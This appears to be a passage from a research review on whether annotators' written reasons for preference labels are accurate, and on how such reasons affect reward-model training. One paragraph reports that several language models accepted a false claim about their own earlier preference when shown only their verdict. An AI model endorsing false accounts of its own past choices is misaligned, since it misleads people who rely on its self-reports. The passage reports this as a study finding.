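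The experiment shows that annotators can write a plausible reason for either response, so a written reason is weak evidence of a firm preference. But the other 91 per cent can't be used to estimate how many labels or reasons are false in ordinary datasets, because annotation tools don't normally swap the responses. Wu's page also hid the other response, which made the swap harder to notice, and some of the justifications still described the response the person had really picked.

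Language models can make the same mistake. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred a response they had actually rejected, and nine almost always corrected the error. But when Wu showed the models only their earlier verdict, without the reasoning behind it, four accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. These models had apparently been checking the claim against their earlier text.

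### Reasons that people report accurately

More recent evidence suggests that people know their own reasons better than earlier work implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices.

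The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, they guessed 0.44 on average. Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without these participants.

Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain their own choices as an outsider would. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights correctly. Observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seem to know something about their own choices that others can't infer. This is an argument for asking annotators for their reasons instead of having a language model guess them from the label.

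The conditions favoured accurate reports, though. Participants could see the attributes, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson would also have expected fairly accurate reports here, because the causes were noticeable and plausible. The task is more like the mushroom and driving experiments than like comparing two essays, where nobody has listed the attributes. Participants also summarized 100 choices, whereas an annotator has to explain just one.

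People can also claim to use more features than they do. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions. Those who completed all five sessions then scored the importance of eight features. The people with the most consistent answers had the largest gap between their scores and the weights inferred from their choices. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants relied on very few features but still reported others as relevant. The difference between groups was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and it did not appear clearly in people's written descriptions. If the pattern is real, a learner should be cautious about features that people mention as well as those they leave out.

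### How giving reasons can change the choice

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had ranked from 1st to 44th. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.55 for students who had written about something unrelated.

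Wilson and Schooler suggest that students thought of reasons that were plausible and easy to put into words, then changed their ratings to fit. If so, the reasons may have matched the new ratings well, even though those ratings agreed less with the experts'. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose courses that earlier students had rated highly. The jam study was small, and a person can reasonably disagree with experts about jam. Annotators also have instructions to follow, and writing a reason may remind them to check for errors. In Basu and colleagues' pilot, people compared drives more reliably when they also had to name a feature.

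Other experiments show that explaining can help people find a general rule. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) taught people to sort robots into two categories. Body shape, which was easy to notice, gave the right category for six of the eight examples, while a subtler difference in the feet worked for all eight. People who explained why each robot belonged to its category were more likely to find the rule about feet than those who described the robots, thought aloud or studied freely, but those who described the robots remembered their details better.

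In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) found that explaining made people look for broad patterns and hindered learning when the examples did not all follow one. Suppose an annotator prefers thorough answers, except to questions that need only a yes or no. Explaining every choice might lead the annotator to forget the exception and label more consistently as a result. A reward model could then predict the labels more easily, but it would underrate short answers to yes-or-no questions.

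In both experiments, people explained categories that the researchers had assigned, not their own preferences. The experiments show how explaining can affect what people learn, but they don't measure whether it improves preference labels.

Whether people explain before or after choosing probably matters too. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested this with three language models answering questions about affordable housing. When the models chose first and then explained, 79 to 99 per cent of their choices matched those they made without explaining, compared with 65 to 79 per cent when they explained first. People may behave differently, and an annotator who expects to write a reason may start thinking of one before choosing.

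Explaining a choice after making it can still affect later choices. In the Singapore study, people who explained a choice shifted their preferences towards the face they believed they had chosen, whether or not they had actually chosen it. The shift lasted minutes, but not days or weeks. In an annotation session with many similar pairs, even a short-lived shift could affect the next few labels.

### One preference, different reasons

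Annotators can agree on a label for different reasons, and the same person's reason can change while the label stays the same. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports a study in which annotators judged whether a statement followed from a text, then from a picture of the same scene. Annotators kept the same label in 391 cases, but their reason changed in 157 of these (40 per cent). The figure can't be applied to preference data, because pictures and text provide different evidence and the researchers analysed only items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted.

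*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) studied people who compared responses and picked a reason from a short list, such as "more helpful" or "more accurate". The association between the reason and whether annotators agreed on the label was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Such a list may hide differences, since two people can pick "more helpful" and mean different things.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" might mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating the question can't reveal this difference, because each annotator may answer consistently. A written reason could reveal it, even if it imperfectly describes what caused the choice.

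Researchers could use a dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) to measure how often people give different reasons for the same preference. It includes explanations of individual comparisons and 2,582 prompts, each judged by at least ten people. That measurement would indicate how many of an annotator's points a language model could reasonably be expected to match.

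### Training on both the label and the reason

In the earlier example, people give accuracy a weight of 2 and length a weight of 1, and would choose a slightly more accurate but shorter response about 35 per cent of the time. If having to write a reason makes an annotator ignore length, the figure rises to 60 per cent. The reason "it is more accurate" then accurately explains the label, but the label no longer reflects the annotator's original preference. Checking labels against reasons would not reveal this problem, nor would collecting more data of the same kind fix it.

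Suppose the annotator chooses by length alone, with a weight of 2, but sincerely believes they are choosing by accuracy. If the longer response in every training pair is also more accurate, the labels fit both rules, and the stated reason steers the reward model towards accuracy. On new pairs where the shorter response is more accurate, the model will predict that the annotator prefers it, and will usually be wrong. A test against the annotator's labels would count this as a failure, although the annotator might prefer the more accurate response on reflection.

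A false reason can therefore improve a reward model if it describes a standard that people endorse. It can also cause the model to miss something valuable that people find hard to express, a risk the jam study suggests. Developers have to decide whether the model should predict annotators' choices or learn the standards annotators would defend, and they can't settle that from the explanations alone.

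Labels are also an imperfect standard. In Keswani and colleagues' study, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Changing people's choices on close pairs could be especially harmful. When Wu reversed a random 10 per cent of labels in a preference dataset, reward models lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest differences in score left the models learning almost nothing, whereas reversing the 30 per cent with the largest differences did much less damage. Writing a reason seems most likely to change close choices, though it would not reverse all of them.

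Most comparisons between reasons and bare labels can't detect this effect. Nvidia's bare-label model, for example, learned from annotators who had also written justifications, so any effect of writing on their choices was already in its training labels. Holk and colleagues used separate groups in their robot experiment, but the group that could give reasons also supplied text for training, so the effect of giving reasons can't be separated from the effect of training on them. A cleaner test would randomly assign annotators to explain their choices or not, then train one scalar reward model on each group's labels without the text. A third model, trained on the explainers' labels and text, would show what the reasons contribute beyond any change in the labels.
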